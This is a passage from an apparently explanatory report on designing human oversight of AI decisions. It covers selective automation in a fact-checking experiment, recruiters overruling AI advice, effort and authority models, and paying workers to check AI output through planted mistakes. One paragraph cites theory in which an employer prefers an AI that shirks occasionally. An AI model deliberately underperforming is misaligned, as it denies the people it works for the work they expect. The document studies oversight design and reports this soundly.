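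Real airspace is changing much more cautiously. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has launched an $875 million effort to make American airspace more efficient, according to *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that the FAA's AI tool, SMART, was in use at several airports around Washington by September 2026, though many experts were sceptical. Ryan (2026) writes in *Duffy* that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has promised that AI will enter the airspace gradually and remain under human oversight. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a sceptical Virginia congressman, was partly reassured after talking to the head of the FAA. If controllers continue to separate every aircraft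 themselves, though, a tool can raise a sector's limit only by reducing the work each aircraft requires.

### Comparing person and machine case by case

Designers also need to know whether the person or the machine decides better, and in which cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; last updated August 2026) develops a method for determining this when a decision has two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false.

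For each statement, the AI gives a probability *x* that it is true. The method requires *x* to be calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 are true. Few systems are calibrated to begin with, but a designer who knows the right answers for a sample of cases can correct the scores. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the AI's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group.

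If the system follows the AI alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. Its chance of being right is max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. When *x* is 0.2, for example, the system answers "false" and is right with a probability of 0.8. The method compares that chance with *V*(*x*), the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing *x*.

At *x* = 0.5 the AI has no idea, and following it is no better than tossing a coin. The people in the experiment reached 0.62, so letting them decide added 12 percentage points. The comparison changes as the AI becomes more certain:

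| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of a person who sees the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

People were more accurate than the AI when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69, and just as accurate as the AI at either end of that range. The best policy is therefore selective automation, in which people decide the cases inside the range and the AI decides the others.

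People can see the AI's answer and still do worse than the AI. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse, because they could copy the AI whenever they had no better information. When *V*(*x*) is below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), people must be overruling the AI wrongly more often than rightly.

A designer estimates a whole system's performance by averaging over all its cases. Full automation scores the average of max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and a system in which people always have the final say scores the average of *V*(*x*). Selective automation uses whichever option scores higher for each case, so its estimated score is at least as high as either of the others. Its advantage depends on how many cases the AI is unsure about and how much people improve the score on those cases.

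The method mainly assumes that people's accuracy depends on the probability they see, and not on the wording or on how the designer chose their cases. For example, people who see 0.7 must do equally well whether the AI gave every case 0.7 or gave half of them 0.5 and half 0.9, which average to 0.7. If this holds, a designer can measure *V*(*x*) once and predict the results of many policies without trying them all. The data could come from ordinary operation, as long as people saw the AI's probability and the right answers are known.

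### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues measured *V*(*x*) in July 2024 with 1,501 American adults recruited online. Each participant judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, from a public database, FEVEROUS. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and it had no internet access. Participants saw its probability but could also look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

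People were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. The averages were close because people did much better than the AI on the uncertain statements and worse on the others. An assessor who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that it made no difference who decided.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy.

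| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | One of three AI signals, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No individual AI assessments | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

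Selective automation was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's help. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so human involvement added some accuracy. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

Selective automation also took far less human time, without sacrificing accuracy. When people decided every case and saw the AI's probability, they spent about 45 seconds on each statement. With selective automation, the average fell to about 20 seconds per statement, including the statements that no person saw.

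Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 74.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes sense because a probability near 0.5 gives a person very little information. The improvement came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than having them work on the same ones. If a company has a legal or ethical reason to keep people in charge of every decision, the AI's advice is still worth having, since it raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

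The first-stage predictions were within 1.6 points of the result for every policy. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. This breaks the method's main assumption, though the effect here was small.

### Why people overruled the AI wrongly

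People might overrule a good AI because they don't trust it enough or trust themselves too much. The fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they marked as definitely true, 16% were false.

To separate the two causes, the researchers estimated how good people's own information was from the cases in which they saw no AI assessment. They then compared how far people's answers moved in response to their own information and to the AI with how far they should have moved. A simple version of the calculation uses odds, where a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If the two sources of information are independent, and true and false are equally likely to begin with, a perfect reasoner multiplies their odds:

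final odds = (own odds)^*c* × (AI odds)^*b*, with *b* = *c* = 1

A *c* above 1 means the person gives too much weight to their own information, and a *b* below 1 means they give too little to the AI. The fact-checkers had a *c* of 1.6 and a *b* of 0.8. In an earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and others, *c* was 0.87 and *b* only 0.26.

Suppose a person's own information makes a statement 80% likely to be true, while the AI gives it 15%. A perfect reasoner would put it at 41% and answer "false". Someone with the fact-checkers' weights would put it at 70% and answer "true". Someone with the radiologists' weights would put it at 68% and give the same wrong answer, but almost all of their error would come from neglecting the AI.

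Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it depends on more assumptions than the main results. People also spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident (effort crowd-out), but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own information.

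The distinction matters for training because the two groups seem to have needed different lessons. Telling these fact-checkers how reliable the AI was would have done little good, since they needed to learn how often they were wrong when they felt certain. The radiologists seem to have needed to learn how reliable the AI was. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a guess, because it rests on one experiment with each group.

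### What changes with a better AI

GPT-4o is now old, and Agarwal and colleagues used their method to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026. They had the newer model assess 5,000 of the statements, calibrated its answers, and combined them with the *V*(*x*) they had measured in 2024, rather than repeating the experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
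|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 80.4% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation | 75.7% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases best left to people | 45.5% | 14.2% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, giving people the final say on every case is slightly more accurate than full automation (74.1% against 73.3%), but with Sol and web search it is clearly less accurate (83.0% against 86.4%). Sol's better advice makes people more accurate, but the AI's own accuracy rises more. Sol is confident about most statements, and those are the cases where people wrongly overrule the AI.

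The gain in the GPT-4o column is less certain than the loss in the Sol column. When people actually decided every case, in the second stage of the experiment, they scored 72.3%, a point below the AI alone. A safer conclusion is that giving people the final say made little difference to accuracy with GPT-4o (2024) and would lower it by several points with Sol (2026).

Selective automation still sends about one statement in seven to people, but its advantage over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, because most of the remaining cases are near the edges of the range, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. A company might reasonably decide that 0.4 points does not justify the cost of a review team.

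The improvement does relieve the capacity problem. In the illustration with 40 cases an hour, the older model would send 45.5% of them to a reviewer, which would require 73 minutes of work every hour, too much for one person. Sending 13.9% would require 22 minutes. With the older model, a company with one reviewer would have to narrow the range and send only the cases closest to 0.5, where human judgement adds most.

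These estimates assume that human behaviour stays the same. The participants were members of the public in 2024, and people who have since used much better models might overrule them less often, which would reduce the loss from giving a person the final say. But a statement that is still hard for Sol after a web search is probably also hard for a person with a search engine. The finding that people did slightly better on statements that were easy for the AI supports this. If so, the share of cases best left to people is lower than 13.9%.

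The dataset also contains mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 random statements, they disagreed with the official answer on three and found too little information to judge another three. They also checked 20 of the statements that Sol had apparently got wrong. The official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of these, and Sol was wrong on the other eight. The sample is small, but it suggests that Sol's real accuracy is higher than 86.4%, and that people would have fewer errors to correct than that figure implies. Sol may also have found the dataset online during its searches, although the researchers think Sol's many apparent errors make this less likely.

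### Evidence from other tasks

Older experiments on many tasks besides fact-checking show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

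Both results come from the same experiments, so whether a system looks successful can depend on the comparison used. A hospital that compares its doctors before and after they get an AI tool will probably see an improvement, but it won't find out whether the tool would be more accurate without the doctors.

When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

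One of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows this particularly well, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who were good at identifying birds also knew when to ignore the AI. With hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, so on this explanation they had no good basis for deciding when to overrule it. The fact-checking results fit this hypothesis, although there the comparison varied from case to case within one task.

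Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their results were promising but inconclusive. Results also looked better for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, than for those that involved choosing between options. The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest, since the experiments predate current models and their results varied enormously. But its main lesson still matters, because as AI overtakes people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will start to hurt performance in more systems where it used to help.

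Evidence is mixed on whether experts do better than the public. Interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes the study of more than 225 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but seeing its assessments did not make them more accurate on average. The assessments improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

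Moehring attributes the harm to overlapping information. The radiologist and the AI assess the same X-ray, so their assessments often reflect the same information, but the radiologists treated the AI's assessment as independent evidence. A possible remedy is to hide the AI's assessment when it is uncertain. In the fact-checking experiment, doing so barely reduced accuracy.

The MASAI breast-screening trial took place in clinical practice, but it cannot show whether the radiologists' final say helped or hurt, because it did not compare radiologists using AI with software alone. It compared them with radiologists working without AI, a comparison that usually favours AI assistance.

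Medicine also needs a different measure from the fact-checking experiment, which counted both kinds of mistake equally. If a clinic considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a false alarm, its software should recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, instead of above 50%. The clinic would then have to compare people and software by the total harm from their mistakes. The method of Agarwal and colleagues allows mistakes to be weighted unequally, but the range of cases that should go to people would be very different.

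### Where people know something the machine does not

A person can improve on a more accurate machine if the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. The benefit came from combining several opinions, which differs from giving one doctor the power to overrule one machine.

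People and machines are most likely to make different mistakes when they have different information. In the fact-checking experiment, people consulted outside sources for 64% of the statements, while GPT-4o had no internet access. People's assessments were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's, and they helped a lot in the cases GPT-4o was unsure about. Part of that advantage was temporary, since web search alone raised Sol's accuracy from 80.4% to 86.4%.

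Other advantages are harder to remove. A repair crew can phone a power company's control room to say that someone is standing next to a damaged line, and a patient may mention a symptom that is not in the records. An operator with this kind of information can be right to overrule software that is better on average. Experiments often miss this advantage because they give the person and the machine only the same file. A company that wants to know what its staff contribute should therefore measure *V*(*x*) while they do their normal work, with access to their telephones, colleagues and patients.

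The company should also record why staff overruled the software. If the reason is usually a fact the software never received, the company can let staff keep the final say in cases where such facts are likely to come up, or find a way to give those facts to the software. If staff had only the same information as the software and read it differently, the company can check how often they were right.

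## Choosing how capable the automation should be when people ease off as it improves

When a company measures what its staff contribute, it learns how they perform with their current software. If the software improves, the same people may put in less effort. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, although this did little harm to their accuracy. In jobs that involve searching for information, reduced effort could do more harm, and the most capable automation available might not be the best choice.

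### Effort and the final say

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses this with a model of a single decision. An organisation must choose among several projects that look the same until they are investigated. A blind choice could turn out very badly, so without more information the organisation does nothing and gets a payoff of 0. The AI discovers what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and an employee does so with probability *e*. Effort raises *e*, but the employee dislikes effort, and each additional unit is more unpleasant than the last.

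The AI picks the project worth most to the organisation, with a value of 1. The employee prefers a different project, worth only α to the organisation. A lorry driver, for example, might prefer a route that passes a friend's town. If α is 0.9, the organisation loses a tenth of the value when the driver chooses. The driver gets 1 from the preferred route and a smaller amount, β, from the route that is best for the organisation.

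Suppose the AI has the final say. The organisation gets 1 if the AI finds the best project, and α if only the employee finds something:

organisation's payoff = *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α

The employee's work makes a difference only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*, so the employee gains 1 − *E* from each unit of effort *e*. If the total cost of effort is *e*²/2, the next unit costs *e*, and a rational employee stops when cost equals gain, at *e* = 1 − *E*. Working with an AI with *E* = 0.7, the employee makes only 30% of the effort they would make alone.

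If the employee has the final say, the payoff changes:

organisation's payoff = *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*

An employee who finds their favourite project now always gets it. One who finds nothing relies on the AI's recommendation, which is worth β to them and is available with probability *E*. Finding the project is therefore worth 1 − β*E* more to them than finding nothing, so they choose effort *e* = 1 − β*E*. They still ease off as the AI improves, because the fallback gets better, but less than they would if the AI had the final say, since it could then make their work pointless even when they had found something.

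Putting *e* = 1 − *E* into the first formula gives *E* + α(1 − *E*)². The table uses α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

| *E* | Effort, AI has final say | Payoff, AI has final say | Effort, employee has final say | Payoff, employee has final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
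| 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Without an AI, the organisation gets 0.90. If it gives the final say to an AI with *E* = 0.44, it gets about 0.72, because the AI doesn't fully make up for the employee's reduced effort. The organisation gets back to 0.90 only when *E* reaches 0.89.

An organisation that has to use the AI should leave the final say with the employee until *E* reaches 0.875, and give it to the AI after that. This threshold comes from comparing the payoffs under the two arrangements. The paper also gives an expression, (1 − α)(1 − 2*E*), for the benefit of AI over human authority, but this is the difference between what a slightly better AI would add under each arrangement.

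The example assumes that an employee with no AI makes full effort and always finds a project, which is generous to people. Suppose instead that the employee cares half as much about the outcome and so makes half the effort. With the AI in charge, the payoff is then *E* + 0.45(1 − *E*)², which starts at 0.45 and rises steadily as the AI improves. With this effort cost, the payoff dips only if the unaided employee gives the organisation more than half of what a perfect AI would. Where people do a job badly or reluctantly, the fact that they ease off is a weak reason to avoid better automation.

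### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who has the final say and by whether the organisation would want a better one:

| | A better AI helps | A worse AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the final say | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Person has the final say | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is good enough to decide alone, so the organisation should train it as well as possible. Augmentation AI suits an organisation whose AI is still fairly weak and whose employees largely share its goals and don't ease off much. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of software that ranks loan applications but leaves the lending decision to a person.

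With unreliable AI, the organisation follows the machine's answer whenever there is one, but keeps the machine less capable than it could be so that employees still prepare for the cases where it gives no answer.

With antagonistic AI, the employee has the final say, but the organisation biases the AI towards choices that the employee particularly dislikes. The employee then works harder to avoid having to fall back on them. The organisation benefits only if the bias hurts the employee sufficiently more than it hurts the organisation.

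Stanford HAI illustrates the difficulty with the example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI would annoy these managers, so they would read every application, but they would do it to argue for their favourites. If the organisation lets the AI overrule them, hiring becomes fairer but the managers stop trying.

Unreliable AI is harder to justify than its place in the table suggests. In the worked example, the payoff first falls and then rises as the AI becomes more capable, so the organisation should use either the best AI it can get or none. The same is true for the whole family of effort costs that the example comes from. A mediocre AI could be the best choice only if people kept working hard until the AI reached some level of capability and then eased off abruptly.

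### The recruitment experiment

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua looked for this effect among 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. Each read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

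Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or nearly perfect, and told them how accurate it was. They judged four applications without help and eight with the AI and feedback on their answers. The results below come from the other 32 applications, leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

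| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, including confidence (out of 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be chance, but they did not clearly open more of the applicants' information. Their decisions were correct one percentage point more often, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap is more convincing on the score that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, where it is borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

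People with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as people with no AI. So the better AI hardly made anyone ease off, despite what the paper's title suggests, while the worse one made people more careful than usual. Recruiters with the better AI also did slightly better, if anything, than those with none, though Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* describes them as doing worse.

Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the worse AI. It raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the others. The near-perfect AI raised the share by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 for the rest, probably because the experienced ones were more inclined to trust their own judgement. The groups were small and recruiters rated their own experience, so the pattern is only suggestive.

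### Would the AI have done better alone?

The behavioural economics writer Jason Collins points out in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that an AI that is right 85% of the time would have scored 85% if nobody had changed its decisions. That is about ten points higher than either group scored. The 75% AI alone would have matched the recruiters who used it.

The figures on following advice suggest that recruiters lost the ten points by overruling the AI too often. They overruled the 85% AI in about 26 cases out of 100. To end up at 74.4%, they must have been wrong in about 18 of those and right in about 8. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overruled it in 15% of cases, and they would have scored higher if they had paid less attention. For this task, the firm's best choice was to use the 85% AI without recruiters. Using a worse AI to keep them alert would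 have addressed inattention, when the problem was that they overruled good advice.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because it is small and barely significant, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The two groups also read different descriptions of their AI. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one was described as having performed "well" and made "some". If the wording made people careful, a firm could get the same care by describing a good AI more cautiously.

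The experiment also tested only part of what recruiters do. They could not meet the candidates or call a former employer, and nobody had written an application to trick the software. Dell'Acqua notes that websites now help applicants do this. A recruiter who can spot such an application can correct an AI that misses it, so the case for removing people is weaker in ordinary hiring.

### Counting the same evidence twice

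Adding an AI can make people's decisions worse even if they try as hard as before, because they may count the same evidence twice. Moehring thought the radiologists in the chest X-ray study had done this. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

In one of their examples, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds no information, and a doctor who counts both will believe the chance is 83.1% when it is still 6.5%.

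In the model, a person has to estimate some quantity, and the aim is to make the average squared error small. Person and AI each draw on a common pool of clues. The more clues the AI has, the higher its precision, *A*. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the person's own clues and what everyone knew beforehand each have a precision of 1, the errors are:

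- person alone: 1/2
- AI alone: 1/(1 + *A*)
- person with AI, counting shared clues twice: 1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*², where *T* = 2 + *A*

The second term in the last formula is the penalty for overlap. The table below gives the results for an overlap of 0.67. Its last column is for someone who has the same AI but correctly allows for the shared clues.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, no double counting |
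|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

For a person who counts twice, the best arrangement changes as the AI improves. The person should work alone until the AI's precision reaches 0.68, then with the AI until it reaches 1.10, and after that the AI should decide alone. If the overlap is below a half, the AI helps from the start, and the first stage disappears. If it is above 0.75, the middle stage disappears, and the decision should pass straight from the person to the AI as soon as the AI is the more precise of the two. (The figure of 0.75 depends on the precisions chosen here, but the figure of a half does not.)

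The last column shows the results for someone who has learned to allow fully for the overlap. This person always does better with the AI than without it, and at least as well as the AI alone. Partial learning would raise the point at which the AI should take over. Engineers can reduce the overlap by training the AI to predict what people miss.

Keeping the person may still not be worth the money. When the AI's precision is 1.3, even the perfect user reduces the error only from 0.435 to 0.427, and few employers would pay a salary for so small a reduction.

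Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But it might not happen in a job that depends heavily on clues the AI cannot get, such as how a patient looks and moves, because the AI could run out of clues before it passes the threshold. Nobody can yet use the model to identify those jobs, because the overlap still has to be measured in real work.

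### Holding capability back

Several theorists have found conditions under which a worse AI gives better results. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models decision makers who want the AI to be wrong, because that proves their own worth or spreads the blame. In this model, a less accurate AI can help by making them rely on it less. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) finds that an employer may sometimes prefer an AI that shirks occasionally to one that always works, because an AI can respond when its human colleagues shirk.

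Designers can easily underestimate how much more attentive users must be to make up for a worse AI. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and its user catches a fifth of the mistakes, so that 4% get through. With an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, the user would have to catch 60% of the mistakes, three times the share, to get back to 4%. They would have to do this without wrongly overruling the AI any more often, and the extra checking takes time. In the recruitment experiment, the worse AI increased the time per application by about half, and the apparent gain in correct decisions may not be real.

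In some jobs, choosing weaker automation also raises a moral problem. A hospital that deliberately installed the weaker of two diagnostic tools would have to tell a patient harmed by that tool that the hospital owned a better one. It could defend the choice only with good evidence that its doctors harm fewer patients when working with the weaker tool than with the better one. Declining to pay for further improvement is easier to defend than degrading an existing tool, because it at least saves money.

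Before limiting an AI's capability, an organisation should find out whether its staff overrate it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide their time among projects, where a better AI lets them spend less time on each and finish more. If they judge the AI accurately, total output rises as it improves. If they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and output can fall over some range of improvement. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. The first remedy for overrating is therefore to show people how often the AI is wrong.

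Qi and Wang's workers put the effort they save into more projects, whereas Athey's employee just works less. If a company's staff spend less time on each case, the company should check whether they are handling more cases before it concludes that better software has made them lazy.

A less wasteful way to limit an AI is to restrict which cases it handles and keep it as good as possible at those. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organisations benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which of its work to check. This is another reason to give climbs and descents back to air traffic controllers. Lowering an AI's accuracy across the board makes sense only if people respond strongly to the change, other ways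 of keeping their attention have failed, and a trial has shown that the people and the AI perform better together.

### Hiding some of the output

A designer can keep a capable AI and show people less of what it produces. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 paper on the oversight of AI, compared several kinds of help for human raters and found that showing them evidence without the AI's own answer worked best. But between two rounds of the study, raters' accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence then gave no significant improvement.

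Hiding the AI's answers also deprives people of the correct ones. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some people saw the AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence, while others worked on parts of those questions without seeing its answers. Those who saw the answers were 25.1 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right, and the two groups did not differ significantly when it was wrong. People who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not, so showing answers does carry a risk, but in this experiment hiding them sacrificed a lot of accuracy for no clear benefit.

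The case for hiding the AI's output is stronger when the person and the AI use much the same information and the AI is the weaker of the two, which is the first stage in the model of Amin and colleagues. Delaying the output until the person has formed an opinion can also make sense, as the MASAI trial did with its marks on mammograms. An organisation that hides the output of an AI that is clearly better than its staff mostly preserves their effort while making the result worse.

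### Paying people to check

Checking is dull, and it becomes less rewarding as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why paying for accurate results doesn't solve this. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a worker who makes effort *e* catches a share *e* of its mistakes, the result is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *e*). A worker who gets *R* for each correct result gains only *Rp* from a unit of effort, because effort changes nothing when the AI is right. With the same effort cost as before, *e*²/2, the worker chooses *e* = *Rp*.

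To keep effort at 0.5, the employer has to pay 5 per correct result when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, 50 when it is wrong in 1%, and 500 when it is wrong in 0.1%. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, however complicated, the cost of keeping people's effort up grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Their solution is for the employer to plant mistakes in the AI's output and pay the worker a bonus for each one corrected. The employer does this in a small share of tasks, where it already knows the right answer. If 5% of tasks have a planted mistake and the bonus is 10, the worker's effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however good the AI is. The worker then catches half of the planted mistakes, so the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task.

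The planted mistakes have to look natural, or workers will learn to spot them without checking anything else. Real mistakes the AI made in the past work best. In simulations of data-labelling projects, the method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 70% to 80%, but Yin and colleagues assumed how workers would respond and did not test this on real workers. In live work, someone also has to make sure that any planted mistake that workers miss never reaches a patient or customer.

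Paying for checking matters most where workers can gain by skipping it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who choose between doing a task themselves, handing it to the AI, and handing it over and then checking the result. With payoffs from one of their examples, take a worker who is bad at checking and gets 75% of tasks right alone. Success is worth 8 to the worker, failure costs 6, and doing the task takes effort worth 1:

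- doing the task: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5
- handing it to an AI that is right 65% of the time: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1
- handing it to an AI that is right 70% of the time: 0.70 × 8 − 0.30 × 6 = 3.8

With the weaker AI, the worker does the task and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI's success rate improves to 70%, the worker hands the task over to it, and the employer's success rate drops to 70%. Nobody has misjudged anything, so better information about the AI would not help. The loss disappears once the AI is as good as the worker.

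Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking leads more workers to check and reduces such losses. The employer needs to be sure the checking is real, though, and planting mistakes tests this better than measuring time on a page. Paying for checking is defensible when people can find mistakes if they try and those mistakes cost more than the checking. It would have been a poor choice in the recruitment experiment, because the recruiters were already overruling the AI too often.

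### Removing the person

According to the Wharton summary, an organisation that finds vigilance too expensive may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. This is often better than the likely alternative, which is paying someone to approve everything when they check almost nothing. Relying on the AI alone is defensible if it outperforms the best arrangement with a person, including one with selective automation or paid checking, and if the organisation can tolerate the remaining failures. Both conditions need testing on real cases, with staff working as they normally do.

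Full automation is hard to reverse, because people who stop doing the work gradually lose the skill. It also doesn't meet the needs of an organisation that wants a person involved for accountability or legitimacy. Such an organisation may still keep a person involved, but it should take the lost accuracy into account, and it has no reason to make the AI less capable as well.

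## Checking that people can take over when the automation fails

Organisations often keep a person in an automated system as a backup. This is worthwhile only if that person can do the work when the automation stops. They may be unable to because they do not know what the system is doing at that moment, or because they have lost the skill to respond.

A takeover can fail because the person has lost track of the situation or because their skills have faded. A rail signaller who looks away from the screens can lose track of the trains within minutes, but can usually catch up with a good display and a little time. Skill fades much more slowly, and studying a display doesn't restore it. A signaller who hasn't routed trains by hand for two years may know where every train is and still cause a jam at the junction. To find out which problem caused a failed takeover, an assessor can repeat the exercise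 with a full briefing and more time. If the person then succeeds, the problem was situation awareness, and better displays or earlier warnings may solve it. If they still fail, they probably need practice.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020; "DOA" means degree of automation) gives the example of software that helps surgeons find their way around a patient's body. A highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but if it makes an error, the surgeons who relied on it most should do worst.

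The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. To be included, a study had to compare different degrees of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure either performance on that task after the automation unexpectedly failed, or people's situation awareness before the failure. Some also measured workload.

The researchers ranked the designs in each study from least to most automated and checked whether the results rose or fell in the same order. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

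| What the studies measured | Average tau | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 | Performance improved |
| Workload | −0.24 | People reported less work |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | People knew less about the system's state |
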